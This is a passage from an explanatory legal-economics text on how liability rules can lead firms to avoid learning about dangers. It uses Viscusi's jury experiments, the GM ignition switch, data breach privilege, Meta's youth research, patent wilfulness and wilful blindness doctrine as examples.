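Real cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of a memo, so Viscusi ran an experiment, published in 2000 as *Corporate Risk Analysis*. He recruited 489 people who were eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a car maker that could have prevented ten deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 a car. The company had not made the change, and a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Participants then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much.

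In one version, the company had done no analysis and believed that the risk was not significant. In another, it had weighed the cost against the lives, valuing each life at $800,000, the amount that courts awarded. In a third, it had valued each life at $3 million, the regulator's own figure at the time. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, describes a follow-up with 206 people that added two versions. In one, a staff engineer had done the analysis and the company had ignored it. In the other, the company explained that similar analyses had led it to strengthen doors and make other improvements that saved more lives for less money.

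| What the company had done | Participants favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 a life | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million a life | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that it ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with its usefulness explained | 76% | $1 million |

Doing the analysis hardly affected whether people wanted to punish the company, but it greatly affected how much they wanted to punish it. The largest award came when the company did the most responsible version of the calculation, which valued each life at $3 million. At that value, the safety change would have cost $40 million and saved lives worth $30 million, so the company was right to leave it out by Learned Hand's test. Viscusi suggests that the $3 million acted as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards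 it, and that people who wanted the company to care more about safety felt they had to name a higher figure than the company had used.

Even if a company had never done the calculations, 85% of participants would have punished it, though with a smaller penalty.

### What this means for a firm deciding whether to look

Suppose a company used the experiment to predict what juries would do. If ten families sued it and it had done no analysis, it would expect to pay each of them $800,000 in compensation and an average of $850,000 in punitive damages (an 85% chance of $1 million), or $16.5 million in total. If it had done the analysis, valuing each life at $3 million, and declined the change, it would expect to pay $93 million. It would then rather spend the $40 million on a change that isn't worth making.

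Suppose there is an even chance that a careful study would find a $10 million way to prevent the same deaths, which is plainly worth buying. A company that does the study will spend $10 million half the time and $40 million the other half, an average of $25 million. That is more than the $16.5 million it expects to pay without a study, so it does not do one, and the cheap solution stays undiscovered. If juries treated companies with and without a study alike, the average cost with a study would fall to $13.25 million, and the company would do it.

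As with triple damages in the earlier testing example, the company pays extra for what it knew only if it leaves some danger in place.

Viscusi therefore proposes a safe harbour. If a company used the government's methods and value of life and found that a safety feature cost more than it was worth, only the company could introduce the analysis at trial. If the analysis found that the feature was worth its cost and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would get no protection. This would remove the penalty in the example. But the company would still estimate costs and accident rates itself, so it could make a feature fail by overstating its cost or understating the accident rate. Viscusi suggests that the Department of Transportation could eventually review and approve the analyses, which would help if it had the staff to check them.

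### Doubts about mock juries

Robert MacCoun, who studies how people make legal decisions, thought the result unsurprising. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, he pointed to the public uproar over Ford's decision not to make a change that cost $11. Participants may have been expressing a settled moral view about trading lives for money, in which case better calculations would not change their minds.

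Critics also doubt that people behave like jurors when they read a short story without witnesses, opposing lawyers or discussion with other jurors. Richard Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* argued that a related experiment by Viscusi and Reid Hastie made a poor case for changing the law. But discussion may not help defendants. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a review of a book by Viscusi, Hastie and others that drew on some twenty such experiments, reported that awards became larger and more erratic when people deliberated as a group. Exxon paid for some of the research in the book while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill.

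The experiment is least reliable as a guide to how often juries award punitive damages. The legal philosopher David Luban told Multinational Monitor (1999) that only about 3% of plaintiffs' jury victories brought punitive damages, with a median of about $50,000. Those figures cover every kind of lawsuit, including many where punitive damages would not be considered, so they are not directly comparable with 85% and $1 million, but they suggest that the worked example overstates the punitive damages a company can expect. Judges also restrain juries, as they did in the Pinto case, and Viscusi found in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that state judges misjudged risks less often than ordinary citizens did.

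The comparison between versions is harder to dismiss, because participants differed mainly in what they read about the analysis. But even without proof that juries behave this way, seeing a rival's memo in the newspapers may be enough to make a manager stop commissioning studies.

### The General Motors ignition switch

Viscusi believes this happened at GM. In February 2014 the company began recalling small cars, mainly Chevrolet Cobalts and Saturn Ions, because the ignition key could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving. According to Consumer Reports (2014), this could disable the power steering, brakes and airbags. GM had linked the fault to 13 deaths, and its engineers had been dealing with it for more than a decade.

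GM's board asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, he and his team interviewed more than 230 people, reviewed 41 million documents and concluded that incompetence and neglect had left the problem unfixed for 11 years. His law firm already worked for GM, and critics questioned his independence. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, called his findings a corporate defence against criminal charges.

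Plenty of evidence showed that GM's staff worried about lawsuits. Viscusi describes company guidance that told them to leave "judgment words" out of their reports, including "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "dangerous", "problem" and "safety". Another memo discouraged drivers of company cars from writing that a fault was "a lawsuit waiting to happen". Some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to a passage of the inquiry report quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Lawyers who handle data breaches have since restricted written reports for similar reasons.

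Much of what went wrong had little to do with fear of lawsuits. GM's engineers knew early on that the cars could stall, but they classified this as a customer convenience issue, apparently without realising that a stalled car's airbags might not work. Valukas (2014) writes in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that so many committees considered changing the switch that he could not work out who, if anyone, was in charge of the decision. Employees used the term "GM nod" for agreeing in a meeting to a plan that nobody intended to carry out. In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper sent GM a report on a fatal crash involving the switch, and Valukas found no evidence that anyone at the company read it. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), the product safety team had tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving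 around a company car park.

The most harmful mistake may have been leaving a part number unchanged. In 2006 an engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved a better switch but kept the old number, so colleagues comparing older and newer cars had no sign that the part was different. He said he did not remember doing it. The World Socialist Web Site (2014), a strongly anti-corporate outlet, says that knowledge of the change would probably have forced a recall. It also reports that GM's top lawyer first heard of the Cobalt lawsuits in January 2014, although more junior lawyers had been receiving warnings about punitive damages since 2010 and had already approved a $5 million settlement. The threat of liability did signal a serious problem, but the warnings reached only people who could not order a recall.

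Viscusi calls it a reasonable hypothesis that earlier verdicts over risk analyses produced GM's habits, but accepts that the causal link "is not known". The guidance on wording supports the hypothesis, because discouraging the word "safety" makes it harder for one engineer to alarm another, whatever the company's lawyers intend. But fear of lawsuits can't explain an unread police report or an unchanged part number, since a company without that fear could have made both mistakes.

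Ignorance did not save GM money in the end, either. In 2005 an engineering manager put the price of a better switch at 90 cents a car plus $400,000 for machinery, and in 2007 GM estimated that a recall would cost $100 million. Viscusi counts only the 13 deaths GM first acknowledged and values them at $9.1 million each, or $118 million in total. That calculation relies on hindsight, and a recall in 2007 would have come too late for some of the victims. However, the true toll was much higher than 13, and GM's compensation fund eventually paid claims for 124 deaths. The company spent $4.1 billion on all its recalls in 2014, and the next year it forfeited $900 million to settle federal criminal charges that it had hidden the defect from the regulator.

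### How lawsuits and reporting duties bring defects to light

A lawsuit revealed that the ignition switch had been changed. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 when her Cobalt lost power and crashed, and her parents sued. In 2013 an engineer working for their lawyer compared the switch from her car with a new one and found that they differed inside, even though they had the same part number. GM's own investigators had missed this for years. The company began the recall in February 2014.

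A company may avoid looking into a danger, but damages give victims and their lawyers a reason to do so, which is an important reply to the argument that liability breeds ignorance. Tamura quoted a similar point from the law professor David Owen, who noted that the first victims spend a lot of effort and money uncovering misconduct and make the task much easier for later ones. But companies can also pay the first victims to keep quiet. GM settled with the Meltons for $5 million before the recall, and Viscusi notes that it had settled other claims over the switch confidentially, without revealing the risk.

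The rules of evidence also partly answer the objection. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, victims generally cannot use a repair or redesign made after an accident to prove that the company was careless or the product defective. Otherwise, fixing a car might look like an admission of fault. (Viscusi's participants all learned that the company had later changed its design, which a federal jury would usually not hear.) But while the rule makes it safer for a company to fix a danger, it does not make it much safer to look for one. It does not cover studies done before the accident, and courts often admit reports that investigate what went wrong.

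In 1974, California's highest court decided in *Ault v. International Harvester* that makers facing strict liability did not need this protection, which keeps later repairs out of evidence. It reasoned that no mass producer would leave a defect in place and risk countless further lawsuits just to keep one repair out of evidence. This reasoning is persuasive for defects the company already knows about, but less so for a suspicion that only a new study could confirm.

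Federal law requires car makers to tell the regulator about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. A company could try to delay reporting by never concluding that a defect existed, and GM's classification of stalling as an inconvenience had much the same effect. In 1983, in another case against GM, a federal court held that the duty also applies when a maker should have determined that its cars were defective. But the penalty was weak. The regulator fined GM $35 million for failing to report the switch defect, the most it could impose and about a third of what GM had expected a recall to cost in 2007.

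Since the early 2000s, makers have also had to send the regulator regular reports of deaths and injuries that people blame on their vehicles, whether or not the company accepts that anything is wrong. This duty depends much less on what the company has chosen to find out. According to the Center for Auto Safety, such reports showed deaths and injuries linked to the ignition switch as early as 2004. In 2007, the regulator looked at the pattern of airbag failures and decided not to open an investigation.

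## Data breaches and social media research: lawyers and the written record

After a data breach, lawyers often explicitly ask for less to be put in writing, whereas some General Motors employees only assumed that the company's lawyers wanted no notes of safety meetings. A hacked company can hardly avoid investigating, since the intruders may still be in its computers, but it can do so without leaving a written account of what went wrong. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, faces accusations that its lawyers limited what researchers could record about harm to children and teenagers.

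### Why a lawyer hires the investigators

Suppose thieves copy a retailer's customer records. If the retailer hires security experts to find out how, customers who sue can demand the experts' report through discovery. If the retailer's outside lawyer hires the experts instead, the report may be privileged, because American courts extend privilege to consultants who help a lawyer give advice. The retailer, its lawyer and the experts therefore usually sign a three-way contract that puts the lawyer in charge. Customers can then get the computer logs, but perhaps not the experts' explanation of them.

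Lawyers coordinated the response to more than 4,000 incidents in 2018, according to *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023). Insurers encouraged this, and the emergency number on many cyber insurance policies connects the caller directly to a law firm. Lawsuits were often the largest direct cost of the early data breaches. In a 2015 survey cited in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), hacked companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying the people affected.

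The three-way contract does not guarantee privilege. Judges ask why the company commissioned the report, and a breach investigation nearly always helps both the lawyer and the engineers who repair the system. After hackers broke into Target in 2013, the retailer ran two investigations. Payment card rules required one, and Target accepted that customers who sued could obtain the results. The other was for Target's lawyers, and in 2015 a federal court let the company keep it private.

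Capital One was less successful. In 2019 the bank discovered a breach that exposed the personal data of about 100 million customers. Its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, directed the security company Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's report set out which defences had failed and what the bank should do next. Debevoise shared it with the bank's legal department, its board and some of its technical staff. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give the report to customers who were suing, because the bank had not shown that it would have commissioned a different report without the prospect of lawsuits. The court noted that Mandiant was already working for the bank before the breach and that technical staff and managers had received the report.

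A similar ruling against Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores, added to lawyers' worries. Under this reasoning, a report on what engineers should fix looks less like legal advice and is harder to keep out of court. Lawyers could improve the chances of privilege by making reports less useful to engineers, or avoid the problem by having no report.

### What investigators no longer write down

Schwarcz and his co-authors interviewed 69 people between 2020 and 2022, including forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and 23 lawyers who handle breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said that the share of cases producing a written report had fallen from about 75% before the Capital One ruling to 25% or less. One investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of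 cases, because it would have to list all the client's mistakes.

The worst breaches were among the least likely to lead to a report. Several lawyers said they might ask for one if hackers had got past good defences, but probably not if the client had been careless or was likely to be sued. Existing reports therefore tend to cover companies that already had good defences and so had the least to learn.

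Lawyers also edited the reports they allowed. One lawyer told investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. A former investigator remembered arguing with lawyers for two or three days about whether a report could call a particular server vulnerable.

Written recommendations worried lawyers even more. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, customers harmed in the next breach can point to the other six as proof of negligence. Schwarcz and colleagues describe several precautions that may help in court but make it harder to stop an attack or prevent the next one:

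| What lawyers do | How it may help in court | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hire investigators who are new to the company | Suggests that the work is for the lawyer | Investigators have to learn the network during an attack |
| Join or control the investigators' communications | Shows that the lawyer is in charge | Delays, during which evidence may disappear |
| Show findings only to a few senior people | Makes the findings look like legal advice | Technical staff may never see them |
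| Keep recommendations out of writing | Leaves no list of advice the company ignored | Staff cannot check progress or use the advice to argue for a bigger budget |

Many lawyers replied that they pass on the recommendations orally. They also pointed out that early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case, a chief executive immediately blamed a break-in on the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun before anyone compromised that machine. An email with the mistaken theory could have misled a jury. But an investigator can't read aloud 7,000 internet addresses for a company to block, and an employee who hears the advice may leave before the company acts on it.

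Interviews cannot show how common these practices are across the industry, and nobody compared later breaches at companies with and without reports. Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) reached similar conclusions in *Lessons Lost*, but from the same number of interviews by an overlapping team, so their paper isn't independent confirmation. The three-way contract, at least, remains standard advice. In June 2026, *Cyber Incident Response*, a guide for hacked companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggested hiring investigators through a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

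### Why companies still test their defences

Many companies pay outsiders to look for security weaknesses before any breach happens. Courts rarely treat this work as privileged, so the test results can become evidence if hackers later exploit a weakness the test found. If fear of creating evidence generally stops companies from looking for danger, we would expect it to stop them from paying for these tests.

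Most of the people interviewed thought that legal risk rarely stopped companies from testing their security. Lawyers softened the wording of some assessments, and one asked for a particularly bad one to stay in draft. But companies had good reason to keep testing, because a break-in can cost them a great deal even if nobody sues. A hacked company may have to stop trading for a week or pay a ransom, which fits Hamdani's point about the other costs of ignorance.

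A company may not save money by going without a written report after a breach. Suppose a report would cut the chance of another $5 million breach by four percentage points, which is worth $200,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that customers will sue and obtain the report, which would add $2 million to the settlement. The expected cost of the report is then $100,000, so the company is better off having it. The company would be better off without it only if the chance of customers suing and obtaining it were above 10%.

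A lawyer whose job is to limit the damage from lawsuits may consider only the $100,000. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few of the lawsuits reach discovery. Schwarcz and colleagues suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger because privilege keeps them in charge of the work. Four firms have most of the business relationships with cyber insurers.

The calculation also leaves out the benefit to other companies, which could use the report to protect themselves from the same hackers. Even a company that correctly weighs its own costs will therefore write down too little.

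### Why cyber insurance did little for security

Insurers pay for the breaches, yet they almost never receive anything in writing from the investigators. One insurance broker said that lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them take screenshots. Insurers accept this partly because they also pay for any lawsuit, so a report that hurts the client in court hurts them too. Some also feared losing customers to less demanding competitors.

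In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security hoped that cyber insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and charge companies less for using them, as fire insurers had done with buildings. But Schwarcz and Wolff report that most cyber insurers still base premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company therefore saves little on its premium by improving its security, just as a doctor saves little by practising more safely when the insurer ignores past claims.

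Insurers can't easily tell how secure a company is. They mostly rely on questionnaires, and a company can honestly answer that its staff need a second code to log in while forgetting a few old accounts that don't require one. Hackers also change their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. One underwriter admitted rebuilding the company's ransomware model from personal understanding because there was so little real data.

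Insurers are partly responsible for that lack of data. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers' claims records often don't show which defences a hacked company had. The lawyers whom insurers supply sometimes don't want anyone to record those defences, in case the record becomes evidence. Insurers are trying to reduce the cost of each lawsuit, but this makes it harder to learn how to prevent breaches.

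Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI. Little data exists on the harm it causes, the systems change quickly, and insurers would find them even harder to inspect than ordinary computer networks. If lawmakers impose more liability on AI companies, insurers may therefore help those companies avoid paying damages without making their products much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for visible and frequent harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars. For other risks, they want governments to require reports, audits and tests early. In cybersecurity, two decades passed between California's data breach notification law and a broader federal reporting law in 2022.

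Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, is more optimistic. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some defences that every customer must have. Trout adds that even crude premiums discourage risky activity if they rise with the size of the business. In Shavell's terms, such premiums can reduce the activity level even if they don't raise the level of care.

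But Trout agrees that lawyers sometimes keep investigators' findings from the companies that need them, and that only new laws can stop this. Wolff accepts in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) that cyber insurance improved somewhat as more data became available. They disagree about how much insurers can achieve, but both want companies to disclose more.

### Meta's research on young users

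A data breach forces a company to investigate, but a social media company can choose whether to study how its products affect children. Meta did a lot of this research, and in September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published some of the findings, which Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. They suggested that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

Soon afterwards Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed colleagues that he was wondering whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. He observed that Apple did not seem to study such problems and attracted less criticism. The email, which came out in a lawsuit by the state of New Mexico, shows that Meta's leadership had noticed the advantage of not knowing about these problems. But Zuckerberg's stated concern was criticism, so the email is weaker evidence about the effect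 of liability.

In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had screened, changed and sometimes blocked research on children's use of virtual reality. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that strangers had made sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality. According to Sattizahn, a manager had the recording and notes of the teenager's account deleted.

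Meta called the accusations a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. It also said privacy law requires companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The approvals show that Meta did not stop studying these issues altogether, but they don't show whether lawyers had removed the most damaging questions or findings.

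The District of Columbia sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of misleading the public about the harm its products did to young people. Meta claimed privilege over messages between its lawyers and researchers, but in October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the District's Superior Court ordered it to hand over some of them. Privilege does not cover legal advice that a client uses to commit or hide a crime or fraud, and Williams found enough evidence that this exception applied. According to the ruling, Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to block or limit findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability.

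Meta replied that these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any research findings. The ruling was about which documents the District could see, and a judge can apply the exception without deciding that a fraud took place. The ruling is still stronger evidence than the researchers' testimony, because Williams had the messages themselves.

In another case, school districts accused Meta of burying a 2020 study called Project Mercury. According to court filings unsealed in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and did not publish the results. It says the method was flawed, which is plausible because participants knew they had given up Facebook, and those who expected to feel better may have reported that they did. But a flawed method would have been a good reason to run a better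 study.

Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman known in court as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. The jury found both companies negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of the total. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for misleading people about the safety of its platforms. Meta disagreed with both verdicts and said it would appeal.

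Neither jury had to decide whether Meta's lawyers had suppressed research. But both saw internal company documents, and a manager at another company might conclude that Meta should have written less down, or just as easily that it should have acted on what it knew.

### Protecting safety work without hiding wrongdoing

If companies avoid written findings because they fear lawsuits, the law could keep those findings out of lawsuits. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new privilege for everything a company writes while responding to a breach. It would apply automatically, so the company would no longer need a lawyer to run the investigation. The company could also share its report with insurers, regulators and business partners without losing the protection.

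Unlike some earlier proposals, theirs would not protect security tests carried out before a breach. Their interviews suggested that companies do these tests anyway, so a privilege would hide evidence of carelessness and achieve little. It is sensible to create a new privilege only if people would otherwise not do the work or not write it down.

American hospitals already have a similar arrangement. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of a medical error to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that the federal government certifies. Patients who sue generally cannot obtain that analysis, but they can still get their medical records. The organisation can compare errors at many hospitals and warn all of them about a common danger.

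One objection is that privilege also protects wrongdoers. The District of Columbia obtained the messages about Meta's research only because a judge set privilege aside. If every study of teenagers had been automatically privileged, Meta could have collected evidence of harm, done nothing, and kept the evidence from the families who needed it.

The hospital law partly deals with this by protecting the analysis but not the original records. Hospitals have tried to extend the protection, but in 2017 Florida's highest court ruled that a hospital could not use the federal law to withhold reports on medical errors that state law required it to keep. A similar rule for social media companies could protect a researcher's frank memo about what to change, while leaving the survey data and results open to discovery. The company would then have less reason to censor the memo, but it could still avoid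 collecting the data.

For this reason, Schwarcz and colleagues would combine their privilege with compulsory disclosure. The 2022 federal law requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, to report serious breaches to the government. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending this duty to severe breaches at any company. But the company would still choose what to examine, and evidence nobody collected would be lost. They also suggest using automatic tools to preserve computer logs and other evidence after a serious breach, and giving this evidence to people who sue. Customers could then prove carelessness without the investigators' report, so investigators could write freely.

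*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation report before settling a major claim over an AI system. It also recommends that governments require disclosure of severe AI incidents and set up a voluntary, anonymous database for other reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. A company that needs the payout would have a strong reason to write the investigation report. But unless the law also protects the report in court, the company's lawyers would still have the same reason to keep bad news out of it.

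These remedies are easier to apply to breaches than to social media. A breach is an event that can trigger a duty to report, and computers record much of what happened. A teenager may become depressed gradually, without any incident to report, and nobody can tell from a log whether Instagram was the cause. Finding out requires designing a study and recruiting people for it. A duty to report incidents would reveal little about harm that nobody had studied, so a regulator would have to order particular studies or give independent researchers access to the company's data.

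## Patents and criminal law: rules that turn on what the defendant knew

Some American companies have tried to avoid learning about patents by telling their engineers not to read them, though the government publishes them for everyone. This goes further than keeping investigators' findings out of writing, because a company that does that still has the findings.

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time. Liability for infringement is strict, so a company that independently develops the same invention without knowing about the patent still owes damages. The Patent Act also lets a judge award up to three times the inventor's loss, but courts have generally reserved this increase for wilful infringement and have usually required proof that the infringer knew about the patent.

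Suppose a company is about to launch a product, and there is a 20% chance that a court would find that it infringes a rival's patent and award the rival $10 million. If the company never reads the patent, its expected cost is $2 million. If it reads the patent, it will learn how much it would cost to redesign the product to remove the risk. The redesign is equally likely to cost $1 million, which is worth paying, or $3 million, which is not. With ordinary damages, reading the patent would cut the company's expected cost to $1.5 million ($1 million half the time and $2 million the other half).

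If courts tripled the damages for every patent the company had read, leaving the product unchanged would cost it $6 million on average, so it would pay for even the $3 million redesign. Its average cost after reading the patent would be $2 million, the same as if it had not read it. Since reading the patent would also mean paying engineers and lawyers for their time, the company would leave it unread.

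### Why companies told engineers not to read patents

Lemley and Tangri (2003), in *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game*, described lawyers giving companies much the same advice. They wrote, in a passage that Stanford Law School quotes, that "ignorance is bliss" for a possible infringer. At the time, a company that learned of a patent had a duty to take care not to infringe it. In practice, it had to pay for a lawyer's formal opinion, because a jury could hold the failure to produce one against the company.

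After hearings on patents, the US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2003 that some companies did not read their competitors' patents for fear of triple damages. The law professor Dmitry Karshtedt quotes the report in *Enhancing Patent Damages* and recalls that, when he was a scientist in Silicon Valley, a supervisor criticised him for finding a relevant patent through a Google search. After learning some patent law, Karshtedt concluded that the supervisor had been right, though the rule still seemed strange to him.

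Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor at Stanford, surveyed researchers to find out how common such instructions were. In electronics and software, 37% reported that someone had told them not to read patents, according to Stanford Law School, and worries about wilful infringement were less common in biotechnology and chemistry. But *Who reads patents?* (Ouellette, 2017) found that fear of extra liability kept few researchers from reading patents. Many of those who received the instruction may have ignored it or had no interest in patents anyway.

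Companies have other reasons to leave patents unread. Ouellette noted in IPWatchdog (2013) that many scholars believe patents contain little useful technical information and a lot of confusing legal language. Lee and Melamed (2016), in *Breaking the Vicious Cycle of Patent Damages*, argue that many fields have so many patents, with so many owners, that checking them all before using a technology is neither practical nor desirable. Some companies would therefore skip the search even if courts never tripled damages. But these reasons don't explain the instructions not to read patents, because an employer who merely thought patents were useless could have let engineers decide for themselves whether to read them.

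The patent evidence is unusual because it shows companies openly choosing ignorance for a legal reason. It also shows that strict liability doesn't remove the incentive to stay ignorant if the law adds a large penalty for knowing. An unread patent doesn't usually injure anyone, as an untested chemical can, but it costs its owner money and may lead engineers to repeat work that someone else has done.

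### How two court rulings changed the incentive

In 2007 the appeals court that hears American patent cases made it safer to know about a patent. Its ruling in *In re Seagate* abolished the duty of care and confirmed that a company did not need a lawyer's opinion (Brothers and Weinstein, 2008, *Analyzing Allegations of Willful Patent Infringement Claims After Seagate*). To get extra damages, a patent owner now had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the company had taken an objectively high risk of infringing a valid patent. The owner also had to show that the company knew of this risk or that the risk was too obvious to miss.

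A company could escape the extra damages with any reasonable defence, even one its lawyers thought of only after the lawsuit began. In the example, a company with a good argument against the patent could read it and still expect to pay only $2 million if it left the product unchanged. Reading would then be worthwhile again if it cost less than $500,000.

But the same rule protected deliberate copiers. Stryker, an American maker of surgical equipment, won about $70 million from its competitor Zimmer over a device for cleaning wounds. The trial judge tripled the award after hearing evidence that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy Stryker's products. The appeals court removed the increase because Zimmer's lawyers had put forward reasonable defences at trial.

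The U.S. Supreme Court considered that case together with another in *Halo Electronics, Inc. v. Pulse Electronics, Inc.* (2016) and rejected the *Seagate* test. Judges now look at what the infringer knew when it acted, so a defence that its lawyers devise years later no longer protects it. The ruling also lowered the standard of proof and gave trial judges more discretion. This made it easier to punish copiers but riskier to read patents. Ouellette warned within days that companies might again decide that the danger of reading patents outweighed anything they could learn.

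Justice Stephen Breyer tried to limit that danger in a separate opinion, which two other justices joined. According to Mayer Brown's *Patent Act—Standard for Enhanced (Willfulness) Damages*, Breyer thought extra damages inappropriate where the infringer "knew about the patent and nothing more". Mayer Brown's *7 key takeaways for litigating willful patent infringement* (2022) reports that after a further ruling in 2021, findings of wilfulness stayed fairly stable while awards of extra damages declined, which suggests that judges are using their discretion. Reading a patent is therefore less risky than the example assumes, but it still carries a risk that companies unaware of the patent usually avoid.

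Karshtedt writes that under the appeals court's approach, a company would count as innocent even if it had a policy of never searching for patents, never opening letters from patent owners and telling its lawyers never to mention a patent. A patent lawyer he knew compared such a company to a driver who puts on a blindfold and later says, truthfully, that they didn't know about the pedestrians they hit.

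Some judges have become less tolerant of policies against reading patents. In 2019 the owner of several patents on tracking a person's movements sued HTC over its virtual reality headset, alleging that HTC told employees not to review other people's patents. Judge Rodney Gilstrap, in Texas, let the claim of wilful infringement go ahead on the theory that such a policy could amount to wilful blindness. *Willful Blindness*, a guide by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, notes that another court rejected a similar claim that year. Gilstrap decided only that the owner could try to prove its case, but a company with such a policy can no longer be sure that it will help.

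Karshtedt would solve the problem by letting courts award extra damages against companies that recklessly failed to search for patents. A large company that launched a product without checking its closest competitor's few patents could owe more, while one that searched in good faith would be safer than it is now. Other areas of law already work this way. For example, makers of dangerous products can owe punitive damages even if they did not know about the particular defect.

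Lee and Melamed's objection applies to this proposal too, because a duty to search thousands of vague software patents could cost more than it saved. Karshtedt would therefore let the duty vary by industry, and courts would have to decide how much searching was reasonable in each.

### Wilful blindness

The doctrine Gilstrap applied comes from criminal law, where many offences require proof that the defendant acted knowingly. In 1882 a federal judge in New Jersey told a jury it was a "great misapprehension" to think people could shut their eyes to every source of information and then plead ignorance. English courts had been saying something similar for about twenty years.

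The best-known American case is *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in Tijuana, Mexico, offered Charles Jewell $100 to drive a car into the United States. Jewell checked the glove compartment, under the front seat and in the boot. He noticed an unusual empty space in the boot but did not investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana inside. Jewell said he hadn't known about the drugs, but a federal appeals court upheld his conviction, holding that a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it.

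The *Model Penal Code* had proposed a more exact rule in 1962. Under section 2.02(7), people know a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The judges who dissented in *Jewell* complained that the trial judge had not explained either part of this rule to the jury.

The modern test comes from a dispute over deep fryers. SEB, a French company, had patented a fryer that stayed cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it had no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent. Pentalpha sold its fryers to Sunbeam, which resold them in the United States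 for less than SEB charged.

SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing Sunbeam to infringe SEB's patent. Liability for direct infringement is strict, but a company that induces another company to infringe is liable only if it knows that the other company's acts infringe a patent.

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), named after Pentalpha's parent company, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that wilful blindness is enough to establish knowledge. To be wilfully blind, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk. The appeals court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk, which the justices thought too easy to prove.

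Pentalpha still lost under the stricter test. The Court could think of no reason for Pentalpha to hide the copying from its lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later. Pentalpha's president, John Sham, held several American patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually have no American patent markings.

### Who still escapes

Suppose a law punishes anyone who knowingly lets a banned solvent into a river, and a factory's waste water contains that solvent. Five people could have stopped it:

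| Person | What they believed | What they did | Likely result under *Global-Tech* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift supervisor | Had seen a laboratory result showing the solvent | Kept the plant running | Knew |
| Plant manager | Believed two engineers who said the solvent was almost certainly there | Cancelled the next laboratory test | Wilfully blind, which counts as knowing |
| Production manager | Thought there was a one-in-five chance | Cancelled a different test | At most reckless |
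| Regional director | Thought it very likely | Never asked | Probably reckless, though courts may differ |
| Vice-president | Never suspected, because the plants reported only output and costs | Never asked for safety reports | At most negligent |

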